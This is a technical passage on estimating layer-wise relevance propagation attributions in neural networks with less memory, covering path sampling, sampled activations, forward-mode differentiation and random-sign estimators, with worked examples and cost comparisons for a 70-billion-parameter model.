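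Negative shares are an obstacle here too, because the product of two negative numbers may exceed any product of positive ones. The search therefore maximises absolute relevance. To find further paths, it groups the remaining ones by the layer where they first depart from the best path, searches each group and repeats the procedure. It discards paths with negative relevance and continues until it has as many positive ones as the user wants. With the gamma rule and $\gamma \geq 0.2$, more than half of the strongest paths were positive.

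This search is exact for paths through units, but users of graph networks usually want paths through nodes. The relevance of a node path is a sum over all the units in its nodes, and one cannot exchange the maximum with that sum. Xiong and colleagues therefore approximate the search by choosing each node after adding up its units, which ignores differences in how those units pass relevance further down. This also reduces the memory for one layer of a 1,000-node graph from about a billion numbers to a million. The approximation found most of the true strongest paths when $\gamma$ was at least 0.2 but did poorly with LRP-0, and it has no proven error bound.

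On a simulated epidemic among 1,000 people, the approximate search found the strongest path in 0.14 seconds and the strongest 25 in 1.2 seconds. An exhaustive search would have taken more than $10^{11}$ seconds. The top five paths included the actual chain of infection in 94 percent of cases.

A list of strong paths is useful when a few paths carry most of the relevance, as in an infection chain, but it cannot replace the sum over all paths. If every unit divided its relevance equally among 1,000 units below, each path through ten such layers would carry $10^{-30}$ of the output, so no list of practical length would account for a noticeable part of it.

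For long prompts, Tan and colleagues compute joint relevance only between pairs of layers and collect the results in an attribution graph. Its nodes are the hidden states of the tokens at each layer, and its edges show how much relevance passes between two of them. An ordinary backward pass first gives each upper state $h^{(j)}$ a modified gradient $g^{(j)}$. To divide that state's relevance among the lower states $h^{(i)}$, the program holds $g^{(j)}$ constant, treats the inner product of $h^{(j)}$ and $g^{(j)}$ as a new output and applies gradient times input:

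$$A_{ji} = \sum_m h^{(i)}_m \frac{\partial \langle h^{(j)}, g^{(j)} \rangle}{\partial h^{(i)}_m} ,$$

where $m$ runs over the coordinates of the lower state.

The prompts from GAIA2, a benchmark of agent tasks, averaged 12,374 tokens. Since each token can receive information from itself and all earlier tokens, a prompt of that length has about 77 million possible edges between two neighbouring layers. Tan and colleagues pack targets into batches, drop weak targets, and delete edges with negligible relevance. They first build the graph for whole hidden states, so that a later analysis has to examine individual coordinates only in the parts that look important.

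Pruning makes the graph readable, but the many weak edges it removes can together carry substantial relevance. Even the complete graph does not determine the relevance of longer chains of tokens. Two edges that meet at a hidden state may carry relevance through different coordinates of its vector, in which case multiplying their shares assigns the chain relevance that never passed along it.

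## Estimating relevance by sampling paths

A program that follows random paths from the output down to the inputs can estimate relevance without computing it for a whole layer at a time. No published method appears to do this for LRP to save memory. The estimator below is derived by combining known techniques, but nobody has reported testing it on a large model.

### Related methods

Zhang and colleagues defined their scores through random walks but computed the probabilities exactly. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) extends the idea to negative shares. It describes the whole alpha-beta family of rules as a game in which a walk moves down the network and the turn passes to the opposing player at each negative weight. An input's relevance is the output score times the difference between the two players' weighted visits to that input. This method also computes its heatmaps exactly, using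 a backward pass that takes 0.10 seconds per image on the image transformer ViT-B/16.

Even whole path distributions can be compared without sampling. *Playing the Network Backward* measures how far apart the distributions of two networks are. The measure factorises by layer, so one backward pass computes it exactly. When random weights replaced the trained ones, the path distribution was about as far from the original as the distributions of two random networks are from each other, but the heatmap on ViT-B/16 still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original heatmap.

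Other work approximates attributions without sampling paths. Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, remove weak relevance at each layer to produce a heatmap with fewer highlighted inputs, rather than to save memory. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reduces memory use, but for a different attribution method that uses second derivatives. Combining a low-rank approximation with processing the text in windows cut peak memory by 30 to 40 percent and runtime by 40 to 50 percent on models up to Llama 3.1 70B, while keeping 92 to 96 percent of the full method's quality scores. Second derivatives take much more memory and time to compute than anything in LRP, so LRP is unlikely to see similar reductions.

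Three methods do combine LRP with random sampling, but for other purposes. Fischer and Schneider (2020), in *On Feature Relevance Uncertainty*, introduce Monte Carlo Relevance Propagation (MCRP), which measures the uncertainty of each pixel's relevance. They leave dropout on, so that every run uses a different random part of the network, and compute a complete z-plus heatmap for each of 100 runs on VGG-16. The mean across runs gives a pixel's relevance, and the spread gives its uncertainty. In their pictures of cats and dogs, the head was highly relevant, while the legs and body had high uncertainty. They present example images but no quantitative test.

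*How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2020) treats the weights as uncertain. Its method, Bayesian LRP (B-LRP), draws 100 sets of weights, again using dropout, computes a heatmap for each, and takes a percentile of the relevances at each pixel. If a pixel's 5th percentile is positive, its relevance is positive in 95 percent of the heatmaps. In a photograph of a castle, standard LRP also highlighted a lamppost, but the 5th percentile did not. On 300 ImageNet photographs, removing the pixels ranked highest by the 5th percentile lowered the output faster than removing those ranked highest by standard LRP.

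*SmoothLRP* (Raulf, Däubener and colleagues, 2021) varies the input instead. It averages the heatmaps of 50 noisy copies of an image, which reduces background noise. It also uses the spread among the 50 heatmaps to detect images altered to fool the classifier. It flagged 138 of 253 altered images, and whitening the pixels with the most variable relevance restored the correct label in 44 of them.

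Each of these runs is a complete LRP computation, so doing them one after another takes at least as much memory as a single explanation and 50 to 100 times as long. The averages also converge to the mean relevance over many networks or many inputs, which generally differs from the relevance for the original network and input.

### The estimator

Let $p(j \mid k)$ again be the share of unit $k$'s relevance that goes to unit $j$ below, and let $c_k = \sum_j |p(j \mid k)|$ be the total absolute size of $k$'s shares. A walker starts at the output with a weight $W$ equal to the output score $y$. At each unit $k$, the program does two things:

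1. It draws the next unit $j$ with probability $|p(j \mid k)| / c_k$.
2. It multiplies $W$ by $c_k$ if the share is positive and by $-c_k$ if the share is negative.

When the walker reaches an input, the program adds $W$ to that input's total. After $n$ walks, it divides each total by $n$. Under the z-plus rule, every $c_k$ is 1, so $W$ never changes and the program only counts how many walks end at each input.

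The estimator is unbiased. To prove this, let $I_l$ be the unit that the walker visits in layer $l$ and $W_l$ its weight there. The claim is that the average of $W_l$ over all possible walks, counting only those that visit unit $k$, equals the relevance of $k$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ W_l \, \mathbf{1}\{I_l = k\} \big] = R_k .$$

This holds at the output, where the walker starts with weight $y$. Suppose that it holds in layer $l$. From unit $k$, the walker moves to $j$ with probability $|p(j \mid k)|/c_k$, and its weight changes by the factor $c_k \, \mathrm{sign}\, p(j \mid k)$. The product of the two is $p(j \mid k)$, so

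$$\mathbb{E}\big[ W_{l-1} \, \mathbf{1}\{I_{l-1} = j\} \big] = \sum_k p(j \mid k) \, \mathbb{E}\big[ W_l \, \mathbf{1}\{I_l = k\} \big] = \sum_k p(j \mid k) R_k = R_j .$$

The claim therefore holds in every layer down to the inputs. The proof does not require the shares to sum to one, so it also covers the epsilon rule, which loses some relevance at each unit. The proof also allows other sampling probabilities. If the walker moves to $j$ with probability $q(j \mid k)$, the program multiplies the weight by $p(j \mid k)/q(j \mid k)$. This requires only that $q$ be positive wherever the share is not zero.

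This correction is much older than LRP. *Fast Compute via MC Boosting* (2026) traces it to a method that Forsythe and Leibler published in 1950 for inverting matrices with random walks. *Regenerative Ulam-von Neumann Algorithm* (2024) explains that a matrix with negative entries cannot supply transition probabilities, so the walk follows a different matrix and carries the ratio between the two as a weight. The average weight arriving at $j$ after $k$ steps from $i$ is the entry $(i,j)$ of the $k$-th power of the original matrix. LRP multiplies a different matrix at each layer, but the argument is the same.

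The excitation method of Zhang and colleagues can be written as a matrix inversion. If $Q$ holds the step probabilities between the units above the lowest layer, the expected numbers of visits are the entries of $(I - Q)^{-1}$. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) notes that, for general matrices, random walks sometimes converge more slowly than deterministic solvers but are very easy to run in parallel.

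### Error in the small network

Under the z-plus rule, two thirds of the walks in the small network end at $x_1$, and each adds 6 to its total. The mean is 4, and the variance of a single walk is

$$6^2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 8 .$$

The standard error, the typical size of the random error, is the square root of the ratio of the variance to the number of walks, so eight walks give a standard error of 1.

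With LRP-0, the shares of $h_2$ are 3 and −2, so $c_{h_2} = 5$. A walker that passes through $h_2$ arrives at $x_1$ with a weight of 30 or at $x_2$ with a weight of −30.

| Path | Probability | Weight on arrival | Probability times weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y \to h_1 \to x_1$ | 1/3 | 6 | 2 |
| $y \to h_1 \to x_2$ | 1/3 | 6 | 2 |
| $y \to h_2 \to x_1$ | 1/5 | 30 | 6 |
| $y \to h_2 \to x_2$ | 2/15 | −30 | −4 |

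The last column adds up to the exact relevances, 8 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. The variance for $x_1$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 6^2 + \tfrac{1}{5} \times 30^2 - 8^2 = 128 ,$$

so a standard error of 1 takes 128 walks. The variance for $x_2$ is also 128, although its relevance is only −2, so with 128 walks the typical error is half the size of the relevance itself.

When the shares are non-negative, every walk has weight $y$, so the error is easy to predict in a network of any depth. For an input that receives a fraction $r$ of the output, the relative standard error after $n$ walks is $\sqrt{(1-r)/(rn)}$. A token with 5 percent of the relevance needs 1,900 walks for an error of 10 percent, while an average token in a prompt of 4,096 needs about 410,000. Sampling therefore finds the few most relevant tokens quickly but takes very long to score every token accurately.

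### Cancellation in deep networks

With signed shares, the weight grows at every layer. If the shares of every unit have the same total absolute size $c$, each walker reaches the inputs of an $L$-layer network with a weight of $\pm y c^L$. Adding up the variances of all inputs gives

$$y^2 c^{2L} - \sum_i R_i^2 ,$$

so the number of walks needed for a fixed error grows roughly as $c^{2L}$. Under the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, $c$ is 3 for every unit that has contributions of both signs. Ten layers then multiply the number of walks by about 3.5 billion. A value of $c$ only slightly above 1 also causes trouble in a deep model, since $1.1^{160}$, the factor for 80 layers, is about 4 million.

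The relevances can stay moderate while this happens. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, Gibaru and Nyiri measured a median absolute relevance at the inputs that was 21 times the output. They computed it exactly, so positive and negative messages cancelled whenever they met at the same unit. A walker carries one message at a time, so nothing cancels until the program averages the finished walks. The same problem arises with linear systems, where the variance of a random-walk estimate can easily be infinite even when the exact series converges, according to *Multi-way Monte Carlo Method for Linear Systems* (2016). In a network with finitely many layers, the variance is always finite, but it can be far too large for any realistic number of walks to average out.

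Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, study a related question: how fast does an average of complete heatmaps converge, for example in SmoothLRP? Their answer uses Hoeffding's inequality. If all values lie within a range of width $B$, then

$$m = \frac{B^2}{2t^2} \ln \frac{2}{\delta}$$

independent heatmaps are enough to keep the error of a given score below $t$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The error falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$ for LRP and gradients alike, but $B$ differs. For a network with $n$ layers and an output relevance of 1, they prove that the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1 + \beta$ satisfies

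$$B = \begin{cases} 1 & \beta = 0 \\ 2^{n-1} (1 + 2\beta)(1 + \beta)^{n-1} & \beta > 0 . \end{cases}$$

Neither value depends on the size of the network's weights, whereas the corresponding bound for gradients contains the product of the weight norms of all layers.

For z-plus ($\beta = 0$), about 18,400 heatmaps are enough to keep the error below 1 percent of the output with 95 percent probability. The same number applies to path sampling, because each walk adds either nothing or the whole output to a given input. With $\beta = 1$ and ten layers, the bound $B$ is 786,432. This is loose, because multiplying the total absolute shares of the layers gives a range of at most $(1 + 2\beta)^n$, which is 59,049. The bound of Binder and colleagues for the gamma rule is also loose. It applies only when $\gamma$ is large enough to outweigh the negative contributions. As $\gamma$ grows, the bound approaches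 $2^{n-1}$, although the rule approaches z-plus, which has a range of 1.

In their experiments, complete heatmaps were much more stable than these bounds suggest. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they averaged two separate sets of heatmaps from randomly altered copies and measured the distance between the averages. On ResNet-50 with 100 noisy copies, the median distance for squared gradients was 655 times that for $\beta = 0$ and 102 times that for $\beta = 1$. The distance for $\beta = 1$ was therefore only about 6.5 times that for $\beta = 0$, despite the network's 50 layers. Much of the gradient's disadvantage came from differences in scale. When the researchers scaled the averages to the same length, the ratios fell to 3.1 and 1.3. With 25 copies, altered in colour and brightness, the gradient did slightly better than $\beta = 1$.

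Averaging complete heatmaps benefits from the cancellation inside the network, so the modest difference between the two values of $\beta$ is not evidence that path sampling would work with signed shares.

### Reducing the variance

This table shows the effect of better sampling on the small network. All the schemes are unbiased, and each scheme's variance equals the number of walks needed for a standard error of 1.

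| Rule | Sampling scheme | Variance for $x_1$ | Variance for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-plus | Each step in proportion to the shares | 8 | 8 |
| Z-plus | Last step computed exactly | 2 | 2 |
| LRP-0 | Each step in proportion to the absolute shares | 128 | 128 |
| LRP-0 | Each step with equal probabilities | 96 | 76 |
| LRP-0 | Whole paths in proportion to their absolute relevance | 48 | 80 |
| LRP-0 | Last step computed exactly | 50 | 50 |

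Equal probabilities do better than proportional ones under LRP-0 because the proportional walker visits $h_2$ too rarely. Its probabilities reflect that $h_2$ receives only a third of the relevance, but not that large positive and negative contributions follow below. This advantage is unlikely to survive in wide layers, where most connections carry very little relevance and uniform walks mostly follow paths that barely matter. *PHEW* (2020), which uses random walks to decide which weights to keep in a sparse network, compares walks that favour large weights with uniform ones. In a randomly initialised network, the expected product of absolute weights along a path is higher for walks that favour large weights by a factor of $(\pi/2)^L$, or about 91 for ten layers.

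Importance sampling means drawing more often from the parts that contribute most to the result. For whole paths, the best choice in terms of total variance is to sample them in proportion to their absolute relevance. A program can do this step by step if it first computes, for each unit, the total absolute relevance that one unit of relevance turns into on its way to the inputs:

$$A_k = \sum_j |p(j \mid k)| \, A_j , \qquad A_i = 1 \text{ at the inputs.}$$

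In the small network, $A$ is 1 for $h_1$ and 5 for $h_2$, so the walker goes to $h_2$ with probability 5/7 instead of 1/3, and every path arrives with a weight of 14 or −14. The program can compute $A$ during the forward pass, but must store one extra number per unit. There is also no gain if all units have the same total absolute share, as they nearly do under the alpha-beta rule, because $A$ is then the same throughout a layer and the probabilities do not change.

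Favouring strong connections without correcting the weight would produce a different explanation rather than a more accurate estimate of the original one. *Playing the Network Backward* does this deliberately, with a temperature setting that concentrates relevance on each unit's dominant inputs. On ViT-B/16, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised the fraction of attribution inside the object's outline from 0.46 to 0.72 on validation images. But the version tuned to increase this fraction, which also included other changes, did worse than the unmodified rule in a pixel-removal test (7.48 against 6.97, where lower is better).

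Computing some steps exactly is more effective. In the last row of the table, the walker stops at $h_1$ or $h_2$, and the program divides the walker's weight between the two inputs according to their exact shares. In a deep network, the same idea leads to merging, where many walkers move down together and the program adds the weights of those that meet at the same unit, so positive and negative weights cancel there.

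*Fast randomized iteration* (2015) develops this approach for repeated matrix multiplication. Before each multiplication, it replaces the vector with a random one that has about $m$ nonzero entries and equals the original on average. For LRP, the program could keep the largest relevances unchanged and keep each smaller one with a probability proportional to its size, dividing the survivors by that probability. It would then propagate the remaining $m$ entries exactly to the next layer and repeat. For a dense matrix of size $n \times n$, each round takes on the order of $nm$ operations instead of $n^2$.

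In the small network, $m = 1$ gives the variance of 50 in the last row, and $m = 2$ gives the exact result. However, each round must also store a vector of length $n$, which is the relevance vector of exact LRP. Merging therefore removes the noise by turning the estimator back into exact LRP.

*Fast Compute via MC Boosting* also discusses reusing the same walks for several problems. This would suit comparisons between two tokens a language model might produce. The program can subtract the two relevance vectors just below the output, as Zhang and colleagues do, and start the walkers there with signed weights, which avoids subtracting two heatmaps with independent noise.

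### When sampling saves memory

Exact LRP holds the relevance of only one layer at a time, which in the 70-billion-parameter example takes 67 MB for a hidden state and 235 MB for an inner activation. A million walkers, with 12 bytes each for position and weight, would take 12 MB. Replacing the relevance vector with walkers therefore saves at most about 0.2 GB of the 146 GB peak for exact LRP with checkpointing.

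Stored activations take up most of the memory, and sampling paths still requires them. To compute the shares of one inner unit at one token, the program needs all 8,192 activations in that token's vector. An attention step needs values from all earlier tokens. The forward pass finishes before the walkers start, so the program cannot know which tokens and units they will visit. It therefore has to store everything or recompute it from checkpoints, just as it would without sampling. Sampling does not lower the minimum activation memory either, because exact LRP with full recomputation can already run with only one layer's activations in memory.

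Sampling can reduce how much data the backward pass reads. A thousand walkers at an expanding matrix read at most 33 MB of weights and activations, whereas the exact pass reads the whole 470 MB matrix. This could shorten transfers when the weights are in main memory, but only if the activations are stored there too. Recomputing them would require the full matrices again.

Sampling saves memory more clearly by avoiding explicit messages, but mainly in comparison with inefficient code. In the example, storing all the messages for one expanding matrix takes 1.9 TB, and a walker never creates them. Exact LRP in its usual form, as a matrix product, does not create them either. For a rule that cannot be written as a matrix product, a program can still compute the messages in small blocks and add them up as it goes, which is exact and needs little memory.

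Sampling is most useful for joint relevance, where the result itself is too large to store. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a table of joint relevance for every pair of inner units, one from each of two layers, has 822 million entries when summed over tokens and takes 1.6 GB. The tables for all pairs of layers would take 5.2 TB. A million recorded paths take at most 320 MB, with 4 bytes per layer for the token and the unit, and can be used to estimate all these tables, as well as joint relevance across three or more layers. Under a non-negative rule, a pair that carries one ten-thousandth of the output appears in about 100 of the million paths, so the error in its estimate is about 10 percent, while a pair that carries one millionth may not appear at all.

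Sampling would then find candidate paths, which the program can check exactly. For graph networks, Xiong and colleagues describe a way to compute the relevance of a single walk with ordinary automatic differentiation. A mask at each layer applies a stop-gradient to every node except the one on the walk, so one gradient computation returns that walk's exact relevance.

Very wide layers or inputs are a fairly weak reason to sample paths, because a layer's relevance vector has the same length as its activation vector, and a GPU that can hold one can usually hold the other. Sampling helps when the program never loads a whole layer, for example with a graph network whose millions of nodes and stored activations are on disk. At each step, the walker reads only the current node's neighbours. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* considers random walks especially useful in this setting, where the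 matrix is very large but has few nonzero entries.

A program can avoid storing any activations by sampling in the opposite direction, from the inputs upward during the forward pass. *Randomized Automatic Differentiation* (2020) samples this way to estimate gradients for training. When the forward pass reaches a number in the computation, the algorithm picks $k$ of the later operations that use it, with equal probabilities, and scales their derivatives to compensate. It skips any number that no sampled connection has reached. *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) explains that the forward pass stays exact and only the backward pass uses the sampled graph.

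According to *Randomized Automatic Differentiation*, sampling paths should save a lot of memory in computations with many independent paths. Dense neural network layers fit this condition poorly because every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so sampled connections soon reach most units. Ordinary backpropagation also stores only a dense layer's activations, not its individual connections.

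LRP can be estimated without a backward pass by sampling paths upward and updating each walker's weight during the forward pass. When a walker moves from $j$ up to $k$ with probability $q(k \mid j)$, the program multiplies its weight by $p(j \mid k)/q(k \mid j)$. It can compute this ratio as soon as the forward pass has produced the sum at $k$, and then discard the lower layer. At the top, it multiplies the weight by the output score. In the small network, with equal probabilities for $h_1$ and $h_2$ and LRP-0 shares, a walker from $x_1$ ends with 4 or 12, and a walker from $x_2$ ends with 4 or −8. The averages, 8 and −2, are the correct relevances, and the variances are 16 and 36. Estimating both relevances with a standard error of 1 takes 52 upward walks, compared with 128 downward walks.

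This advantage disappears in larger networks. All inputs share the same set of downward walks, since a downward walk can end at any input, but an upward walk informs only the estimate for the input where it started. A prompt of 4,096 tokens with 8,192 coordinates each has about 34 million starting points. The weights also vary more with depth, even under z-plus, because the ratio $p/q$ changes from step to step. If the ratios were independent with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, the average squared weight would double at every layer and reach about $10^{24}$ after 80 layers.

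## Sampling stored values and using forward passes only

Path sampling does not reduce the stored activations, which take up most of the memory that a program could save. Two techniques from neural network training do reduce them. One stores a random part of what the backward pass needs, and the other uses only forward passes, which store nothing for later. The applications to LRP in this section are derivations that nobody appears to have tested on a large model.

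### Storing a random part of the activations

The idea of storing only a random part of the values comes from *Randomized Automatic Differentiation*. Its method can sample single paths or whole layers. Between two layers, the program keeps $k$ of $d$ units at random, multiplies their values by $d/k$ and drops the rest. This scaling preserves the values on average, so the gradient estimate is unbiased if the draws at different layers are independent. But when the researchers sampled at every layer, the variance grew exponentially with depth and training did not converge.

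They therefore sampled only the inputs of the linear layers, which take up most of the memory and are needed only for the weight gradients. The derivative with respect to $w_{jk}$ is $a_j$ times the gradient at unit $k$, so each product contains a single sampled activation and the noise does not multiply from layer to layer.

Storing only a random tenth of these activations, with 150 training examples at a time, cut the calculated peak memory of a small convolutional network from 23.1 to 3.3 MB. The peak for a fully connected network fell only from 2.7 to 1.8 MB, because the weights took up most of the total. At equal memory, both networks learned faster with sampling the activations than with using fewer examples per step.

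Thatipelli, Sam and colleagues (2021), in *XConv*, compress the inputs of convolutional layers instead of dropping some of them. The gradient of a convolution weight is a sum over all pixels of an input value times a gradient from the layer above. They write this sum as the trace of a matrix $M$, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, and estimate it with a random vector $z$ whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1:

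$$\mathrm{tr}(M) = \mathbb{E}\big[ z^\top M z \big] .$$

For $r$ such vectors, the program stores $r$ weighted sums of the layer's input and discards the input itself. It regenerates the vectors from their random seed in the backward pass. For a 32 × 32 image with 16 channels and $r = 128$, it stores 128 numbers instead of 16,384. The error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{r}$.

Savings for a whole network are much smaller, because other layers still store their activations. Thatipelli and colleagues report a factor of two or more where convolutions dominate. When they fine-tuned a model that outlines the spleen in CT scans, peak memory fell by 17.5 percent with no loss of accuracy, even at $r = 4$. But when they trained a model to label rock layers in seismic images with $r = 128$, the overlap with the correct labels fell from 0.538 to 0.473. In a comparison on another network, XConv had the lowest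 peak memory, while the version of randomized automatic differentiation that drops activations gave more accurate gradients.

### Why neither method saves memory in LRP

Both methods shrink the activations that weight gradients need, which exact LRP in the modified-gradient form already discards. It still stores the quantities that relevance passes through, such as the ratio $f(z)/z$ and the queries, keys and values. Sampling these at every layer would bring back the exponential variance. If the program kept half of them and doubled those it kept, the average squared weight of a single path would double at every layer, as in the example of upward walks. Averaging over many paths would reduce the noise, but it was not enough in the training experiments.

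Random rounding is a gentler option, which *Randomized Automatic Differentiation* suggests as future work for activation functions other than the ReLU. Since SiLU's ratio lies between 0 and 1, a program could store it in one bit, writing 1 with probability equal to the ratio and 0 otherwise. The stored value would be correct on average, with a variance of at most 1/4. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the two arrays per layer that AttnLRP needs from the feed-forward blocks take 37.6 GB, which random rounding from 16 to 4 bits would reduce to 9.4 GB. The program would have to round the factors by which it multiplies relevance, not the vectors from which it computes them. Rounding queries and keys, for example, would introduce a bias because they enter the exponentials of the softmax. The stored activations would then total about 31 GB, whereas exact LRP with checkpointing needs 5.7 GB,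 so random rounding would save only the time for recomputation.

The denominators of LRP's rules must not be sampled at all. In the small network, $h_2$ receives contributions of 3 and −2, which sum to 1. Suppose the program picks one of the two at random and doubles it to estimate the sum. It gets 6 or −4, and the mean is the correct value, 1. But the rule divides by the sum, and the mean of the reciprocals is

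$$\tfrac{1}{2} \left( \tfrac{1}{6} - \tfrac{1}{4} \right) = -\tfrac{1}{24} ,$$

although the reciprocal of the true sum is 1. With exact numerators, $x_1$ would receive −0.25 from $h_2$ on average instead of 6. Averaging over more explanations would only make the program more certain of the wrong number. Using more draws for each denominator does not reliably help either. With five draws, two of 6 and three of −4 cancel exactly, so the program would divide by zero in 10 of 32 cases.

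If all contributions are positive, division by zero cannot occur, but the estimate is still biased. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and 1, and one of them is sampled at random. The estimated sum is then 6 or 2, and its reciprocal averages 1/3 instead of 1/4, which makes every message a third too large on average. Using the same draw for numerator and denominator conserves relevance, but the sampled input then receives all of it, so each input gets half on average regardless of its contribution. An unbiased program has to compute denominators exactly during the forward pass, when all the contributions are available, and can sample only the quantities it multiplies by.

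### Token relevance from a forward pass

Forward-mode differentiation computes how the output changes along one chosen direction of the input. Starting from that direction, it carries a derivative alongside every activation. Once it has computed one layer's values and derivatives, it no longer needs those of the layer below. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains that forward mode can therefore release intermediate values as it goes.

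This is enough to compute the relevance of a token. Let $x_t$ be the embedding of token $t$, meaning its vector at the input, and let $g_t$ be the modified gradient there. The token's relevance is the sum of the products of their coordinates. Let $v^{(t)}$ be the direction that contains $x_t$ at token $t$ and zeros at all other tokens, and let $J_l$ be the matrix of modified derivatives of layer $l$, counting up from the input. Then

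$$R_t = \sum_m x_{t,m} \, g_{t,m} = g \cdot v^{(t)} = J_L J_{L-1} \cdots J_1 \, v^{(t)} .$$

LRP's backward pass multiplies these matrices from the left, starting at the output. Forward mode multiplies the same matrices from the right, starting at the token. The product is the same, so the relevance is exact. The derivative has to follow LRP's modified rules at each operation:

| Operation | Derivative $\delta$ of the result |
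|---|---|
| Linear layer | The weights applied to $\delta$, without the bias |
| Activation function | $\delta \cdot f(z)/z$ |
| LayerNorm | ($\delta$ − its mean) / standard deviation |
| Attention, CP-LRP | $A \, \delta V$ |
| Product $ab$, AttnLRP | $\tfrac{1}{2} (b \, \delta a + a \, \delta b)$ |
| Softmax, AttnLRP | $s_i \big( \delta x_i - \sum_j s_j \, \delta x_j \big)$ |

In the small network, each input acts as a token with one coordinate. For $x_1 = 1$ the direction is (1, 0). The derivatives are 2 at $h_1$ and 3 at $h_2$, so the derivative at the output is 2 + 2 × 3 = 8. For $x_2 = 2$ the direction is (0, 2). The derivatives are 2 at $h_1$ and −2 at $h_2$, so the derivative at the output is 2 + 2 × (−2) = −2. The values 8 and −2 are the same relevances that the backward pass gives. The direction (1, 2) covers both inputs and gives their total relevance, 6, so a single pass is enough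 to check conservation. A single pass can also give the exact total relevance of a sentence or a document in the prompt.

Changing the input slightly and running the ordinary network would not work, because it would estimate the ordinary gradient, which in a transformer differs from the modified one. Software is also an obstacle. LXT's example code for SiLU defines the modified derivative only for the backward pass, so someone would have to write the matching forward rule. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) noted that PyTorch did not support forward mode well at the time.

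That paper also measured memory, using the library JAX and RoBERTa-large with 16 texts at a time. Beyond a fixed baseline, inference took 328 MB, forward mode 831 MB and backpropagation 24,156 MB. The backpropagation figure comes from training without checkpointing, so it overstates what LRP would need. In the 70-billion-parameter example, forward mode needs about 3 GB to hold one layer's twelve arrays and their derivatives, though a carefully written program could free some of them earlier. Exact LRP needs about 2.1 GB with repeated halving, the practical form of checkpointing that uses the least memory. Forward mode therefore has no clear memory advantage over the best exact backward pass in a network of this depth.

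Forward mode is slow because each pass yields the relevance of only one token. For programs in general, *Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022) gives typical runtimes of 1 to 3 times the original program's for forward mode and 5 to 10 times for backpropagation. The gap is smaller for attribution, which needs no weight gradients. In one example from *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), a gradient-based attribution method for language models, the backward pass to the embeddings took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069 seconds.

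### Random signs

A program can estimate all the relevances from far fewer passes if it puts every token into the same direction with a random sign. It draws $s_t = 1$ or $s_t = -1$ for each token with equal probability, multiplies each embedding by its sign and runs one forward-mode pass along the result. Because the derivative is linear in the direction, the pass returns a single number:

$$D = \sum_u s_u R_u .$$

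Multiplying $D$ by the sign of token $t$ gives the estimate for that token:

$$s_t D = R_t + \sum_{u \neq t} s_t s_u R_u .$$

The product $s_t s_u$ averages to zero for two different tokens, so the estimate is unbiased. The other tokens cause all of the error. Their terms are uncorrelated, so the variance is the sum of their squared relevances, and the standard error of the average over $k$ passes is

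$$\sqrt{ \frac{1}{k} \sum_{u \neq t} R_u^2 } .$$

The small network has only four sign patterns:

| Signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $D$ | Estimate for $x_1$ | Estimate for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| +, − | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| −, + | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| −, − | −6 | 6 | 6 |

The averages are 8 and −2. Each input's variance is the square of the other input's relevance, so it is 4 for $x_1$ and 64 for $x_2$. Path sampling had a variance of 128 for both under LRP-0, although a walk takes much less computation than a full pass. The difference matters more in deep networks. A forward-mode pass computes whole layers exactly, so positive and negative contributions cancel inside the network as they do in exact LRP. The error does not grow with depth unless the relevances do, which makes random signs suitable for the signed rules on which path sampling fails.

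Baydin and colleagues introduced the general form of this estimator for training and called it the forward gradient. They drew a random number for every weight from a normal distribution. Random signs are better because a token's own term is then always $R_t$, whereas normal random numbers add $2R_t^2$ to the variance. In *Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation For Optimization Algorithms*, Shukla and Shin (2023) prove more generally that the relative error is smallest for the distribution with the lowest kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur. Random signs have the lowest possible kurtosis.

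*Beyond Backpropagation* (2024) points out that in training, the variance grows with the number of weights. Token relevance is a more favourable case because a prompt has thousands of tokens rather than billions of weights. Even so, scoring every token takes many passes. If all 4,096 tokens in a prompt had relevances of the same size, reducing the error to 10 percent would take about 410,000 passes, a hundred times as many as computing each token's relevance exactly.

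The estimator does better when a few tokens dominate. Suppose that ten tokens each receive a tenth of the output and the rest receive almost nothing. After 100 passes, the standard error is about 0.03 of the output, so the relevance of each of the ten is a little over three standard errors above zero. But the formula also implies that, after 100 passes, at most 26 tokens can have a true relevance of two standard errors or more, whatever the model. In a prompt of 4,096 tokens, nearly 200 irrelevant tokens would pass that threshold by chance. At four standard errors, fewer than one irrelevant token would pass on average, but at most seven tokens can have a true relevance that large.

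A sensible program would therefore use the random passes to find candidates and then run one exact pass for each. It could also choose sign patterns whose errors cancel. In the small network, averaging the first two rows of the table gives exactly 8 and −2. For 4,096 tokens, a suitable set of 4,096 patterns would also give exact results, but using only 100 of them would be little better than using 100 random patterns.

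### Comparison with a checkpointed backward pass

The next table applies these methods to the 70-billion-parameter model with 4,096 tokens. The figures are calculations that assume blockwise attention, hardware that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, and a forward-mode pass that takes as much computation as two forward passes.

| Method | Forward passes (equivalent) | Time | Peak memory | Result |
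|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward mode, one pass per token | 8,192 | 13 hours | 143 GB | Exact |
| Forward mode, 100 random sign patterns | 200 | 19 minutes | 143 GB | Estimate |
| Backward pass, checkpoint every second layer | 3 | 17 seconds | 146 GB | Exact |
| Backward pass, repeated halving | 5 | 29 seconds | 142 GB | Exact |

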